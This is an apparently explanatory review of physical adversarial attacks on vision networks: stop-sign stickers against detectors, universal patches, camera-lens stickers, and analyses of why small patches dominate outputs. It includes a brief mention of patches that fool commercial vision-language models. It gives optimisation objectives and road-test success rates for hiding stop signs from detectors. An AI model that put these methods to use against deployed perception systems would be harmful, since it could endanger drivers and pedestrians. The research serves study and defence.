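In October 2017, the Illinois group ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the RP2 photographs and videos, including full-resolution versions that Eykholt's group had supplied. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies each region. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) reported in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* that both detectors found the stop sign in every published photograph. In the videos, they found the altered signs about as reliably as real ones. The paper shows sample frames instead of counts because the researchers thought the effect was too strong to need a significance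 test.

Lu and colleagues' explanation was that RP2 had attacked a system no car would use. A car's camera records a whole street, so its software has to find a sign before labelling it. The RP2 tests skipped that step by cropping each image by hand, and Lu and colleagues gave several reasons why this helped the attack.

Cropping and resizing remove most of the effect of distance. A sign looks eight times wider from 5 feet than from 40, but cropping both images to the edge of the sign and resizing them to 32 × 32 pixels makes the sign fill the same square in each, with the distant one only blurrier. Resizing a slanted sign to a square also undoes much of the slant. The classifier's inputs therefore covered a much narrower range of views than the camera's images.

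Detectors also place their boxes inaccurately. Researchers usually accept a box if the area it shares with the correct box is at least half the area the two cover together. A box of the right size can be a third of its width too far to one side and still pass, since the shared area is then 2/3 of a box and the combined area 4/3. A pattern on the sign would therefore have to work wherever it fell inside the box.

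Small inputs may also make the attack easier, because fewer pixels have to change. Each YOLO prediction used a patch of at least 64 × 64 pixels, at least four times as many pixels as the RP2 classifiers received. Finally, a detector can use a sign's surroundings, which a tight crop removes.

Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical pattern that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune. RP2's stickers had been optimised against two particular classifiers, so their failure on YOLO and Faster R-CNN was a failure of black-box transfer. It did not show what an attack designed for a detector could do.

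Eykholt and colleagues later tested part of the cropping argument by repeating the sticker attack with randomly placed crops that kept at least most of the sign. The US classifier gave the attacker's intended label 70% of the time, down from 100%, and the German one 60%, down from 80%. But they still gave a wrong label of some kind 90% and 100% of the time, respectively. Exact cropping had helped the attacker choose the wrong label, but most of the errors did not depend on it. The test did not address distance, because the sign was still roughly the same size in each crop.

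### How errors could be consistent across viewpoints

Lu and colleagues also raised a theoretical puzzle in their October paper. An accurate classifier correctly labels almost every image it receives, so the images it misclassifies must occupy a very small part of the space of possible images. Yet attacks succeed easily, so most ordinary images must have some of these misclassified images close by. Lu and colleagues pictured the regions of error as bubbles or tubes within the space.

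The camera's position relative to a sign can be described by two angles and a distance, and changing any of them produces a different image. If a pattern on the sign fools the network from every position in some range, the images the network gets wrong must include a continuous three-dimensional set, with one dimension for each of these measurements. Nobody trained the network to make such orderly errors, so we need to explain why they line up.

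Lu and colleagues considered two explanations for errors that seemed to persist across views. One was that training on many views of each object might teach a network to treat those views alike, so that its errors would also be consistent across them. They thought this needed compelling evidence, because it would mean that the network generalised better across viewpoints than across labels. The other, simpler explanation was that close cropping had removed most of the variation between views, which left no such consistency to explain.

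The 3D-printed turtle, published at the end of the same month, counts against the simpler answer. Cropping can flatten a slanted sign but not undo a turtle's rotation, which brings different parts of the shell into view. The network still classified the turtle as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

In December 2017, the Illinois group (Lu, Sibai and Fabry) reported in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* that blurring an image or reducing its resolution undid tiny changes made for that one image, but not the large patterns that worked across views. They proposed that tiny changes work through many small numerical effects adding up, which is easily disrupted, while an obvious pattern works because the network recognises it as a pattern. A useful network has to recognise patterns despite changes of view. This idea bears on the research of 2018 to 2022 into why one small region can decide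 the whole output.

### Attacks designed for detectors

In the same December paper, the Illinois group reported that it had fooled detectors itself. The researchers took frames from 12 videos of stop signs and searched for a single pattern that lowered Faster R-CNN's average stop-sign score across all of them. In digital tests, patterns found this way hid the sign in nearly every frame, including frames from new videos. The group then printed three of the patterns at full size and filmed them from a car.

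| Sign | Altered sign found | Nearby real sign found |
|---|---|---|
| First pattern, large change | 65% of frames | 58% |
| Second pattern, large change | 43% | 48% |
| Third pattern, extreme change | 37% | 74% |

Only the extreme pattern had a clear effect, and that effect depended on the background. Against trees, Faster R-CNN found a bright print of it in 1 of 35 frames. Against the sky, it found the same print in 22 of 24 close-up frames. In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) objected that the sign contrasted so poorly with the trees that even a person would have trouble seeing it. Lu and colleagues also tried to confine the change to a small region, as a sticker would, but this worked only occasionally on stop signs and never on faces.

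Eykholt's group released *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017) in the same month. The group's Robohub post, *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks*, reported that YOLO and Faster R-CNN detected the stickered sign only when the camera was 3 to 4 feet away. Chen and colleagues noted that the group had so far shown only a short-range indoor video and had not disclosed its method.

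ShapeShifter, published in April 2018, was a better documented attack on a detector, tested from a moving car. It applied EOT to Faster R-CNN. This detector can propose many regions that contain the same sign, and any of them could produce the correct label, so the attack averaged its loss over all of them. Chen and colleagues changed only the red part of the sign and left the word "STOP" readable.

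The researchers drove towards each printed sign across a car park at 5 to 15 miles per hour, starting about 200 feet away, with a real stop sign next to it for comparison. Faster R-CNN detected the real sign in every frame.

| Intended error | Frames | Labelled as intended target | Labelled as stop sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 405 | 190 (47%) | 1 |
| Sports ball | 445 | 160 (36%) | 0 |
| Any error | 367 | no target | 0 |

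Across the three drives, Faster R-CNN recognised the altered stop signs in 1 of 1,217 frames. In most of the others it detected nothing. Hiding the sign was therefore much more repeatable than getting it labelled as a chosen object. In the indoor tests, the "person" sign produced the intended label from 13 of 15 positions, with an average confidence of about 61%.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, published the full version of their own attack in the same year. It targeted YOLO v2, which divides an image into 19 × 19 cells and predicts five boxes for each, or 1,805 in all. To hide a sign, the attacker has to bring the stop-sign score below the detection threshold in every one of them. The loss was therefore the highest stop-sign probability in any box:

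J = max over all boxes of P(stop sign)

Lowering this number lowers the score of whichever box currently has the highest stop-sign score. The researchers also moved and rotated the sign at random during the optimisation, because early patterns had failed as soon as the sign left its original position in the image. They filmed each sign starting 30 feet (9 metres) away until it left the view, and ran Faster R-CNN on similar videos to measure black-box transfer. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign.

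| Change to the sign | YOLO v2 indoors | YOLO v2 outdoors | Faster R-CNN indoors | Faster R-CNN outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | 86% | 73% | 86% | 40% |
| Two stickers | 85% | 63% | 59% | 19% |

These rates are harder to interpret than ShapeShifter's. The paper gives no miss rate for an unaltered sign, and each video contained only 209 to 249 frames. The version of Faster R-CNN it tested also reported an object only at 80% confidence or more, and this threshold makes a sign easier to hide than the 30% threshold used in ShapeShifter.

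In preliminary tests of an appearing attack, stickers on a wall and a cupboard made YOLO v2 detect stop signs that were not there. The attack succeeded in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video.

In *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018, presented at a security conference in 2019), Zhao, Zhu and colleagues extended both the hiding and the appearing attack to distances of 25 metres and angles of 60°. For the hiding attack, they added a term to the loss that disrupted the sign's features in the network's inner layers as well as its final score. They also replaced random backgrounds with street scenes where a stop sign would plausibly appear. For the appearing attack, they nested one pattern inside another, so that the whole design worked from far away and the centre worked when the camera was close.

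In their road tests, a passenger filmed from a car travelling at 6 or 30 kilometres per hour. The hiding attack succeeded in 60% to 75% of frames and the appearing attack in 63% to 81%, depending on the speed and the type of road.

### Which objections survived

ShapeShifter, which used a real sign as a control, took less than a year to refute the claim that no physical pattern could fool a detector from a moving car. Zhao and colleagues then showed that stickers covering 20% to 25% of a sign could be enough to fool a detector. The Illinois group's failure with small regions was therefore due to a limit of its method.

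The group was right that fooling a detector takes a large, visible change. When Chen and colleagues made their signs less conspicuous, the share of indoor positions at which the detector gave the intended label fell from 87% to 13% for "person" and from 40% to 27% for "sports ball". They left these versions out of the road tests. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019) still described detectors as widely believed to be much harder to fool than classifiers.

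A sign's surroundings also affected how well the attacks worked, as Lu and colleagues had argued. Outdoors, the stickers made by Zhao and colleagues hid a stop sign from YOLO v3 in 77% of frames when the sign had no pole, but in only 53% when it had one. Indoors, with the pole, the rate was 92%. An attack optimised with random backgrounds had a 31% success rate outdoors. Testing a loose sign in a laboratory therefore overstates the danger to a car.

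The evidence on whether these attacks transfer to other detectors is mixed. Six of seven other detectors found a stop sign in all 15 indoor photographs of ShapeShifter's untargeted sign. Stickers that Zhao and colleagues optimised against Faster R-CNN transferred much better, hiding the sign from four other detectors in 58% to 78% of outdoor frames. But their stickers for YOLO v3 had outdoor success rates mostly below 20% on other detectors. An attacker without access to a car's network could not have known which result to expect.

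The evidence most weakened the case for the majority vote, on which the original July argument rested. Lu and colleagues had assumed that attacks are weaker at a distance, so a car would collect many correct frames before the pattern took effect. Zhao and colleagues found the reverse for hiding attacks, which succeeded in 89% of frames at 20 to 25 metres and 70% at 10 to 15 metres. A nearby sign is harder to hide because it gives the detector more detail. At 30 kilometres per hour, a car covers the last 25 metres in three seconds. If the detector misses the sign in most frames and detects it mainly at the end, a majority vote makes things worse by discarding the few correct detections. A rule that stopped the car after a handful of detections would resist hiding attacks better, but appearing attacks could trigger it more easily.

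Zhao and colleagues also reported each video's highest success rate over any 100 consecutive frames, to show that errors clustered for long enough to matter. Against YOLO v3 outdoors, this rate exceeded 93% for most of their stickers. At 30 frames per second, 100 frames last 3.3 seconds, but the camera was moving slowly. One outdoor video took 963 frames to cover about 24 metres, so at a steady pace 100 frames correspond to 2.5 metres of road, which a car at 30 kilometres per hour crosses in 0.3 seconds.

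In these experiments, the researchers recorded video and analysed the frames, but never connected a detector to a car's brakes. Eykholt and colleagues wrote that whether the attack could compromise a full control system remained an open question. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) and other later studies took up that question. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) questioned whether an attacker would bother, since covering a stop sign with a bag or knocking it over takes far less expertise. Signs also blow down in the wind, and some junctions that should have one do not, so a self-driving car has to cope with a missing stop sign even if nobody has attacked its detector.

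## Patches that work in any scene, 2017 to 2019

The researchers who fooled sign classifiers in 2017 fitted each set of stickers to one kind of sign. In December of that year, Brown and colleagues at Google described a patch meant to work in any scene. An attacker could compute it once, without knowing the lighting, the camera angle or the other objects in the scene, and place it beside an object instead of on it.

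### Training a patch on random scenes

Most earlier attacks added something faint to an image. The new patch replaces every pixel beneath it, can take any colour and makes no attempt to go unnoticed. Brown and colleagues computed it by solving

p̂ = argmax over p: E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

- p is the patch, and p̂ is the best patch the search finds.
- A(p, x, l, t) is the finished picture. The function A rotates and scales the patch as t specifies, then pastes it over image x at location l.
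- ŷ is the class the attacker wants, and Pr is the probability the network gives to that class for the finished picture.
- E is the average over random images, locations and transformations.

This is expectation over transformation (EOT) with two changes. The average now covers different images as well as different views, so a pattern that relies on one particular background scores poorly. Brown and colleagues also dropped the penalty for visible differences that Athalye and colleagues had included. The universal perturbations of 2016 already worked on most images, but they altered every pixel and did not target a chosen wrong label.

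Brown and colleagues tested patches for the class "toaster" on five ImageNet classifiers: Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. For each patch size, they pasted the patch at random positions on 400 random test images and counted how often it produced the intended label. They compared four conditions:

- a patch trained on all five networks and tested on the same five
- a patch trained and tested on a single network
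- a patch trained on four networks and tested on the fifth, which measures black-box transfer
- an ordinary photograph of a toaster, as a control.

The paper shows the results as curves. Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), who studied smaller patches in *LaVAN*, read the curves as showing that a white-box patch had to cover about 10% of the image to succeed about 90% of the time. In an image 224 pixels wide, that is a square about 71 pixels wide. The photograph of a toaster succeeded much less often than the patches, so the optimisation had added something that a picture of the object lacked.

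Brown and colleagues also made disguised patches by limiting how far any pixel could differ from a chosen starting picture. One had a tie-dye pattern in the shape of a peace sign. By Karmon and colleagues' reading of this work, a disguised patch had to cover about 35% of the image to work as well as an undisguised one.

In the best-known demonstration, the researchers photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it. VGG16 labelled the picture "banana" with 97% confidence. They then put a printed patch on the table, and VGG16 labelled the new photograph "toaster" with 99% confidence, although the banana was still in view. This was a white-box test, because VGG16 was one of the five networks used to train the patch. The paper gives no confidence figure for any other error, and its curves show only how often the label was "toaster".

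### Transfer to other networks

Brown and colleagues also tried their printed patch on Demitasse, an image-recognition app for phones. They found some transfer, but only when the patch filled a significant fraction of the picture. They suggested that the patch might have worked better if they had restricted it to colours a printer reproduces well.

Later measurements suggest that printing was not the only obstacle. In *ImageNet-Patch*, Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) used the same general method to train ten patches for ten target classes on three older networks. They digitally pasted each patch, which covered about 5% of the image, onto 5,000 photographs at random positions and angles. The table shows the results for these three networks and two others.

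| Network | Used in training | Accuracy without patch | Accuracy with patch | Intended label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | yes | 58.0% | 9.4% | 61.0% |
| ResNet-18 | yes | 69.7% | 28.9% | 43.1% |
| AlexNet | yes | 56.2% | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| Inception v3 | no | 69.6% | 41.2% | 10.6% |
| MobileNet | no | 73.7% | 54.1% | 1.7% |

On twelve networks not used in training, the patches produced the intended label for 0.3% to 10.6% of images. They still caused many other errors, and sometimes raised the intended class's ranking without making it the top answer. On Inception v3, it was among the top five answers for 31.7% of images.

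The 2017 test on a fifth network was easier, because all five networks had been trained on the same ImageNet photographs and two of them, VGG16 and VGG19, have nearly identical designs. Pintor and colleagues' patches were also smaller than the 10% of the image that Brown's white-box patches needed, so a larger patch would probably have transferred better.

Transfer has since become easier to demonstrate. *PhysPatch* (2025) shows one patch leading commercial models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Alibaba to report a stop sign in several driving scenes. These are example screenshots, without a success rate. The paper's explanation is that patches that partly resemble the target object transfer better than patches that look like random noise.

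### A patch that failed when it moved by one pixel

Karmon and colleagues wanted to know how small a patch could be if it only had to fool one network and nobody had to print it. They attacked Inception v3 with a square of 42 × 42 pixels in an image of 299 × 299, just under 2% of the area, and placed it near a corner to avoid covering the main object. Their method maximises the difference between two logits:

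maximise over δ: z_target(x′) − z_source(x′)

Here x′ is the image with the patch δ pasted in, and "source" is the class the network gave the original image. Confidence depends on the gap between the two logits, so raising one while lowering the other widens that gap.

Karmon and colleagues ran the attack with two kinds of pixel values. Legal values stay between 0 and 1, as in any photograph, while unrestricted values can lie outside that range, where no camera could record them. They compared a patch with unrestricted values to a very bright torch shone into someone's eye.

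In the first experiment, they fitted each patch to one image and one position, with no limits on the patch's values. They counted an attempt as a success if the network gave the target class at least 90% confidence. The paper's counts are inconsistent. It describes 100 combinations of image, target and position, but reports success in 79% of 110 and later in 75 out of 100. By either figure, at least three-quarters of the attempts produced a confident error.

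These errors were fragile. When the researchers moved a patch by a single pixel in any direction, the network returned to the original label with high confidence. The patch also failed on other images unless they copied a wide border of the original image with it. Each patch evidently depended on the exact pixels around it.

At every training step in the second experiment, Karmon and colleagues picked a random image from a set of 100 and a random position for the patch, much as Brown and colleagues had done. They stopped training once the target class had received at least 90% confidence for 30 steps in a row. They made patches for 14 target classes, in both unrestricted and legal versions, and tested them in the bottom right corner of 100 new images.

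| Training and pixel values | Tested on | Target class, at least 90% confidence | Target class first | Original label gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image, unrestricted | same image and position | 75% to 79% | 91% | 98% |
| Many images, unrestricted | new images | 43% | 89% | 100% |
| Many images, legal | new images | 28.3% | 74.1% | 78.9% |

Only the last row describes patches that could appear in a photograph, and the researchers created those digitally without printing any of them.

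The first two rows are close to a controlled comparison. They used the same network and patch size and allowed the same range of pixel values, and they differed mainly in whether the images and positions varied during training. Patches trained without that variation failed after a shift of one pixel, while those trained with it put the target class first in 89% of images not used in training. Repeatability therefore came from the optimisation rather than from the strength or confidence of the error, since the patches fitted to one image produced the most confident errors of all.

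The table also shows why researchers have to measure confidence separately from the success rate. Among patches fitted to one image that put the target class first, more than four in five did so with at least 90% confidence. For the legal patches on new images, the share was 38%, so most of the errors counted in the 74.1% fell short of 90% confidence.

In a further test, the researchers slid the unrestricted patches across whole images, testing every second pixel position. On average, the target class received at least 90% confidence at 83% of positions, nearly twice the 43% they found in the corner. The paper doesn't explain the gap. Either the corner was an unusually weak position or the two sets of images differed. An attack's success rate can evidently depend a lot on where the tester puts the patch.

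*Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) found the same difference between patches fitted to one image and patches meant for all images in much newer models, which answer questions about images in words. Using the same pattern on every image took more attempts and succeeded less often than fitting each image separately, because the sensitive regions were in different places in different images. Confidence also still varies widely. In examples from *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026), which tested attacks on models that process infrared images, a version of CLIP labelled people as zebras, giraffes, an elephant or a frisbee, with confidence from 50% to 93%.

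### Easy and hard target classes

Results differed widely among the 14 target classes, which the averages don't show. Karmon and colleagues published the average probability that the network assigned to the target class when legal patches were used, broken down by the image's original class. This selection shows four of the targets.

| Original class | Baseball | Tiger cat | iPod | Volcano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
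| Banana | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.06 |
| Minivan | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Brown bear | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Hatchet | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Academic gown | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

"Baseball" was an easy target for almost every kind of image, and "volcano" was a hard one. Karmon and colleagues tentatively suggest that a baseball can be recognised from local detail, such as its stitching, which fits into a small square, while a volcano depends on the shape of a whole scene. This agrees with the fooling images of 2014, where stitching alone was enough for "baseball". Many of the patches also looked like miniature versions of their targets, with fur or eyes.

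The original class also mattered. Images of academic gowns resisted nearly every patch, for reasons the paper doesn't give. But individual cells are weak evidence. If the figures come from the same 100 test images, spread over about 40 original classes, each cell rests on only two or three photographs. The contrast between "baseball" and "volcano" is more reliable because it holds for almost all the original classes.

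Because of these differences, an attacker can infer little about the success rate for one target from the rate for another. A test that uses only "toaster" or "baseball" could make a network look much weaker than a test that uses "volcano".

### The dispute over salience

Brown and colleagues said they believed their patch works by being more salient than any real object, but they did not measure salience.

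Karmon and colleagues tried to measure how much a patch dominates a network's answer. They took images that a patch had made the network misclassify and changed pixels across the whole image, step by step, until the network returned the original label. They then mapped where the changes were largest, reasoning that a dominant patch should need the most correction.

In one image, a patch had made the network label a killer whale a "baseball". Many of the corrections fell on the patch, but many others strengthened features of the whale's body. In another, the network labelled a sports car an "iPod" with 98% confidence, and the corrections almost entirely missed the patch. The researchers repeated the test on 2,800 images and found the 42 × 42 window with the most correction in each. For legal patches, this window overlapped the patch in 5.2% to 5.4% of cases when they measured correction by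 adding up all the changes in the window, and in 0.6% to 0.7% when they used the largest single change. For unrestricted patches, the overlap was at most 0.5%. They concluded that the network often attributes its answer to parts of the image other than the patch.

A window placed at random would overlap a patch in the corner about 2.7% of the time. The windows overlapped the legal patches about twice as often as that on one measure and a quarter as often on the other. If salience in this sense explained the attack, one would expect much more overlap.

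A more basic problem is that the test doesn't measure what caused the error. The patch must be the cause, because nothing else in the image changed, but a gradient gives only the effect of a small further change. Suppose a patch of strength q adds 40q points to the "baseball" logit, up to a maximum of 10. At q = 1 it adds 10 points, and removing it would remove all 10. But reducing q from 1 to 0.9 changes nothing, so the gradient is zero and the patch is blank on the map. The correction procedure is also itself an adversarial attack. Small changes across the whole image can push a network towards "killer whale" even if the picture really shows a baseball, so the places where those changes accumulate needn't explain why the network answered "baseball".

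A different kind of map supported Brown's view at first. In *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018) used Grad-CAM, which weights the features in a late layer by how strongly each one raises the score of a given class, then combines them into a heat map. They placed patches covering 8.2% of the image in a corner. With ordinary patches, most of the heat for the wrong class lay on the patch. They then trained new patches with an extra penalty for heat at the patch's location.

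| Network | Heat on ordinary patch | Heat on new patch | Intended label with new patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 76.3% | 6.8% | 77.9% |
| ResNet-34 | 61.9% | 8.2% | 90.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 71.3% | 5.3% | 93.6% |

The new patches had no more heat on them than their share of the image area, yet they still produced the intended label in most images. Ordinary patches had done so almost every time, so hiding from the heat map made the attack less reliable. The researchers also tried a method that slides a black square over the image and records how far the score drops. With this method, on another network, the patch's share of the heat fell from 80% to 32%, still well above its share of the area. Patches may have been harder to hide from this method because covering part of an image tests its influence more directly than a gradient does.

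How researchers read a gradient map also affects whether they find the patch. *Jujutsu* (2021), a proposed defence, found that the brightest point of a raw map could miss the patch, while averaging neighbouring points located it. Karmon and colleagues used a measure based on sums, which already did some of this averaging, so noise in the map probably explains only part of their result.

These experiments leave Brown's explanation plausible for ordinary patches but show that an attack can succeed without high salience on a heat map. His explanation also fits some attacks better than others. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) studied printed decals on vehicles photographed from above. Only 0% to 6% of the heat on the map lay within the decal, and in the successful attacks the region that the network marked as a vehicle shrank. Such a decal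 weakens the evidence for an object that is there, so it does not need to stand out as an object itself.

Brown and colleagues had also predicted from their explanation that a detector would label a toaster patch "toaster" and still find everything else. Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, showed that this does not hold for every patch. They trained a patch to increase the errors of the detector YOLOv3 on all the objects in an image, without covering them. Their measure was mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the detector misses objects or reports false ones. With the patch at random locations, the score fell from 55.4 to 13.8, and from 40.9 to 7.2 when the detector reported only objects with at least 50% confidence. A printed version also worked on live webcam video, though it affected distant objects less.

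But Lee and Kolter's comparison with an older method, DPatch, partly supports Brown and colleagues' prediction. DPatch leaves the detector unchanged and optimises the patch so that the detector reports it as an object. The original version used pixel values outside the valid range for an image. When Lee and Kolter kept the values within that range, YOLOv3 often detected the patch with high confidence and still found the other objects. Whether a patch disturbs the rest of the scene therefore depends on what its maker optimised it to do.

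### Stickers on the camera lens

Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, put the pattern on the lens of one camera instead of in the scene. There it would affect everything that camera recorded, whereas a patch in a scene affects every camera that passes. The attacker needs access to the camera but does not have to touch the object.

A lens cannot focus on a dot stuck to its own surface, so each dot appears in the picture as a faint, blurred spot. Li and colleagues modelled a spot of colour γ as

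x′ = (1 − α) · x + α · γ, with α = α_max · exp(−d^β)

where d is the squared distance from the centre of the spot divided by the square of its radius, and β controls how sharply the edge fades. This is the earlier formula for a pasted-in pattern, but with a soft mask, in which α takes values between 0 and 1 instead of switching from one to the other. Several faint spots in different places make this a borderline case of a localised anomaly.

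Such dots can't produce fine detail, so the attacker has far less freedom than with a printed patch. Li and colleagues first measured how real dots looked through the camera, then fixed the dots' size and opacity to match. They could still vary each dot's position and choose from ten colours. They tried all the options for one dot at a time, kept the best, and finished by adjusting the positions with gradients. Each pattern was meant to make the network mistake one class of object, such as keyboards, for one chosen wrong class.

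They tested printed stickers with six dots on a ResNet-50 classifier, filming an object from many angles and distances for 1,000 frames each time.

| Object | Intended label | Frames with intended label | Frames with correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | mouse | 54.8% | 27.1% |
| Keyboard | space bar | 52.2% | 32.0% |
| Street sign | guitar pick | 60.5% | 19.4% |
| Street sign | envelope | 52.5% | 22.2% |
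| Coffee mug | candle | 42.7% | 33.0% |

The intended label was the most common answer in all five videos, which random blur would be unlikely to produce. The rates are shares of frames and don't measure confidence. There is also no control, because the paper doesn't report how the classifier did on the same videos without a sticker. In digital tests on varied ImageNet photographs, the six-dot pattern meant to change "keyboard" to "mouse" succeeded only 36% of the time. The 49.6% success rate in the paper's abstract comes from a digital test with ten dots, not a printed sticker.

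Spots on a lens stay in the same place in every frame, so they don't have to work at different sizes and angles, as a patch in the scene does. To cause repeatable errors, they still have to work as the object moves around behind them.

Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues (2020), in *The Translucent Patch*, extended the idea to detectors and included the control that the earlier videos lacked. They stuck an optimised pattern of eight translucent shapes on a webcam, pointed it at a screen showing driving videos, and ran the detector YOLOv5 on the result. The detector missed 42.3% of the stop signs, compared with 20.6% for a sticker with randomly chosen shapes, so about half the effect would have occurred with any sticker of this kind. The optimised pattern was also fairly selective, hiding only 21.5% of other objects, close to the 19.3% for the random one. In most scenes the detector found the stop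 sign late, which would leave a car less time to respond.

More recent work replaces the sticker with damage that looks accidental. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) modelled small scratches that turn a bright light, such as another car's headlight, into a streak across the picture. Unlike a sticker, which marks every frame, a scratch has little effect until a suitable light reaches it. On recorded street scenes, the streaks made networks that estimate distance from a single image place the target vehicle up to 32% too close or 36% too far away. The researchers also measured large distance errors with real scratched covers, but did not test how a car would respond to them.

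## Why a small region can decide the whole output, as worked out from 2018 to 2022

An adversarial patch leaves most of the image unchanged, and the objects shown there still provide evidence for the correct label. Research published between 2018 and 2022 offers several explanations for why a network may give the attacker's label anyway. Some concern how the network combines information from different parts of an image, and others concern the patch itself, which may contain more evidence for a class than a real object does.

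### Averages without a limit

A classifier's last layer computes the logits from a single list of features for the whole image. In many convolutional networks, including ResNet-50, earlier layers first produce a grid of positions, each with its own list of features describing the part of the image around it. The network then averages these lists, a step called global average pooling. Because a logit is a weighted sum, it makes no difference whether the network averages before or after applying the weights:

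zₖ = (1/n) · Σᵢ (wₖ · fᵢ) + bₖ

Here fᵢ is the list of features at position i, and n is the number of positions. Each position separately contributes wₖ · fᵢ to the logit for class k, and the formula does not limit the size of a contribution.

Suppose the grid has 64 positions. An object adds 12 at each of 40 positions, while a patch elsewhere in the image reaches only 4 positions.

| Source of evidence | Positions | Contribution at each | Total | Logit (total ÷ 64) |
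|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 40 | 12 | 480 | 7.5 |
| Patch, no limit | 4 | 120 | 480 | 7.5 |
| Patch, contributions limited to 12 | 4 | 12 | 48 | 0.75 |

Without a limit, the patch matches the object by contributing ten times as much at each position. If it contributed 200 instead of 120, its logit would be 12.5, and a network choosing between these two classes would give the patch's class 99.3% confidence. With a limit of 12, the object's logit stays at 7.5, and the patch's logit cannot exceed 0.75, whatever the patch looks like.

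Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, looked for such outsized contributions in real networks. They placed patches covering 5% of the image at random locations and measured the norm, or length, of each feature list. In ResNet-50, the largest norm was clearly greater in a patched image than in an unpatched one, and it occurred at the patch. The change in the features at the centre of the patch grew from layer to layer, from 1.05 times the average norm of the unpatched image at an early stage of the network to 1.80, 2.98 and finally 3.39 times.

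Yu and colleagues also estimated how large the change has to be. Call the original features at position i f̃ᵢ and the change caused by the patch f\*ᵢ. They assumed that the weights for the original class and the target class have the same length and are at right angles. A change can then move the gap between the two logits by at most √2 times its own norm, by raising one and lowering the other equally. If the original features also point exactly along the original class's weights, the patch succeeds only if

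√2 · Σ‖f\*ᵢ‖ > Σ‖f̃ᵢ‖

The fewer positions the patch affects, the larger the change at each must be. If a patch affected 4 of 64 positions equally, each change would have to be at least 64/(4√2) ≈ 11 times the average norm. Yu and colleagues used the spread they measured in ResNet-50 to estimate that the largest change must be at least 2.2, and it exceeded that in 99.2% of the test images. The assumptions about direction are idealised, so this is only a rough check on the explanation.

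To test whether large norms cause the errors or only accompany successful patches, the researchers inserted layers that shorten any feature list whose norm exceeds 1.1 times that layer's average, without changing its direction. They then computed new patches against the modified networks, using full knowledge of the limit. The table shows ImageNet accuracy with patches made by the method of Brown and colleagues.

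| Network | No patch, no limit | Patch, no limit | No patch, with limit | Patch, with limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 0.3% | 73.3% | 59.6% |
| Inception v3 | 77.9% | 0.4% | 74.3% | 59.6% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 71.6% | 4.7% | 65.5% | 49.5% |

With the limit, a patch lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 14 percentage points instead of 76. This is good evidence that outsized features cause most of the errors in these networks.

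The exceptions also fit the explanation. One patch still succeeded on a photograph of chocolate sauce, probably because the sauce had so little texture that it produced only weak features. Long, thin patches spread their influence over more positions, so they should depend less on extreme values at any one position. With a slightly stricter limit, ResNet-50's accuracy was 58.3% against square patches and 55.4% against patches four times as wide as high.

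### How far a patch's influence reaches

In the example, the patch reached 4 positions, but a real patch also affects positions it does not cover. The features at each position in the grid depend on a region of the image called the receptive field, and a patch can change those features if it overlaps any part of that region.

When convolutional layers process a single row of pixels and each layer combines a position with its two neighbours, every layer extends the receptive field by one pixel on each side, so after 50 layers it is 101 pixels wide. The central pixels influence the output most, because many chains of connections lead from them to the output and only a few lead from the edges. If all three weights in every layer are 1/3, influence follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of √(50 × 2/3), or about 5.8 pixels, and roughly 95% of it comes from the central 23 pixels. The width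 of this effective region grows only with the square root of the number of layers, while the full receptive field grows linearly.

Yu and colleagues used this theory to explain why the largest norms occur at the patch, and measured an effective radius of 71 pixels in ResNet-50. Their minimum of 2.2 implies that the patch's influence spread over the equivalent of about 16 positions on the network's standard 7 × 7 grid, although 5% of the image corresponds to only two or three positions. This spread helps to explain why real patches work with changes of two to four times the average norm instead of the tenfold contributions in the example.

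A patch would still fail if the network checked local evidence against the rest of the picture. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested how accurate a network can be without such checks. They built BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 whose receptive fields are 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. A BagNet scores each square of the image separately and averages the scores, so it cannot use how the squares are arranged. With 33-pixel squares, the correct class was among the five highest-scoring classes for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. With 17-pixel squares the figure was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet.

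The highest-scoring squares show what such a network uses as evidence. BagNets recognised book jackets mainly by their lettering, and so confused them with printed T-shirts. They often identified the tench, a fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold up their catch for the camera. A BagNet labelled one photograph of a cleaver "Granny Smith", a green apple, because the photograph also contained pieces of cucumber with apple-like edges. VGG-16, an ordinary convolutional network, also misclassified it.

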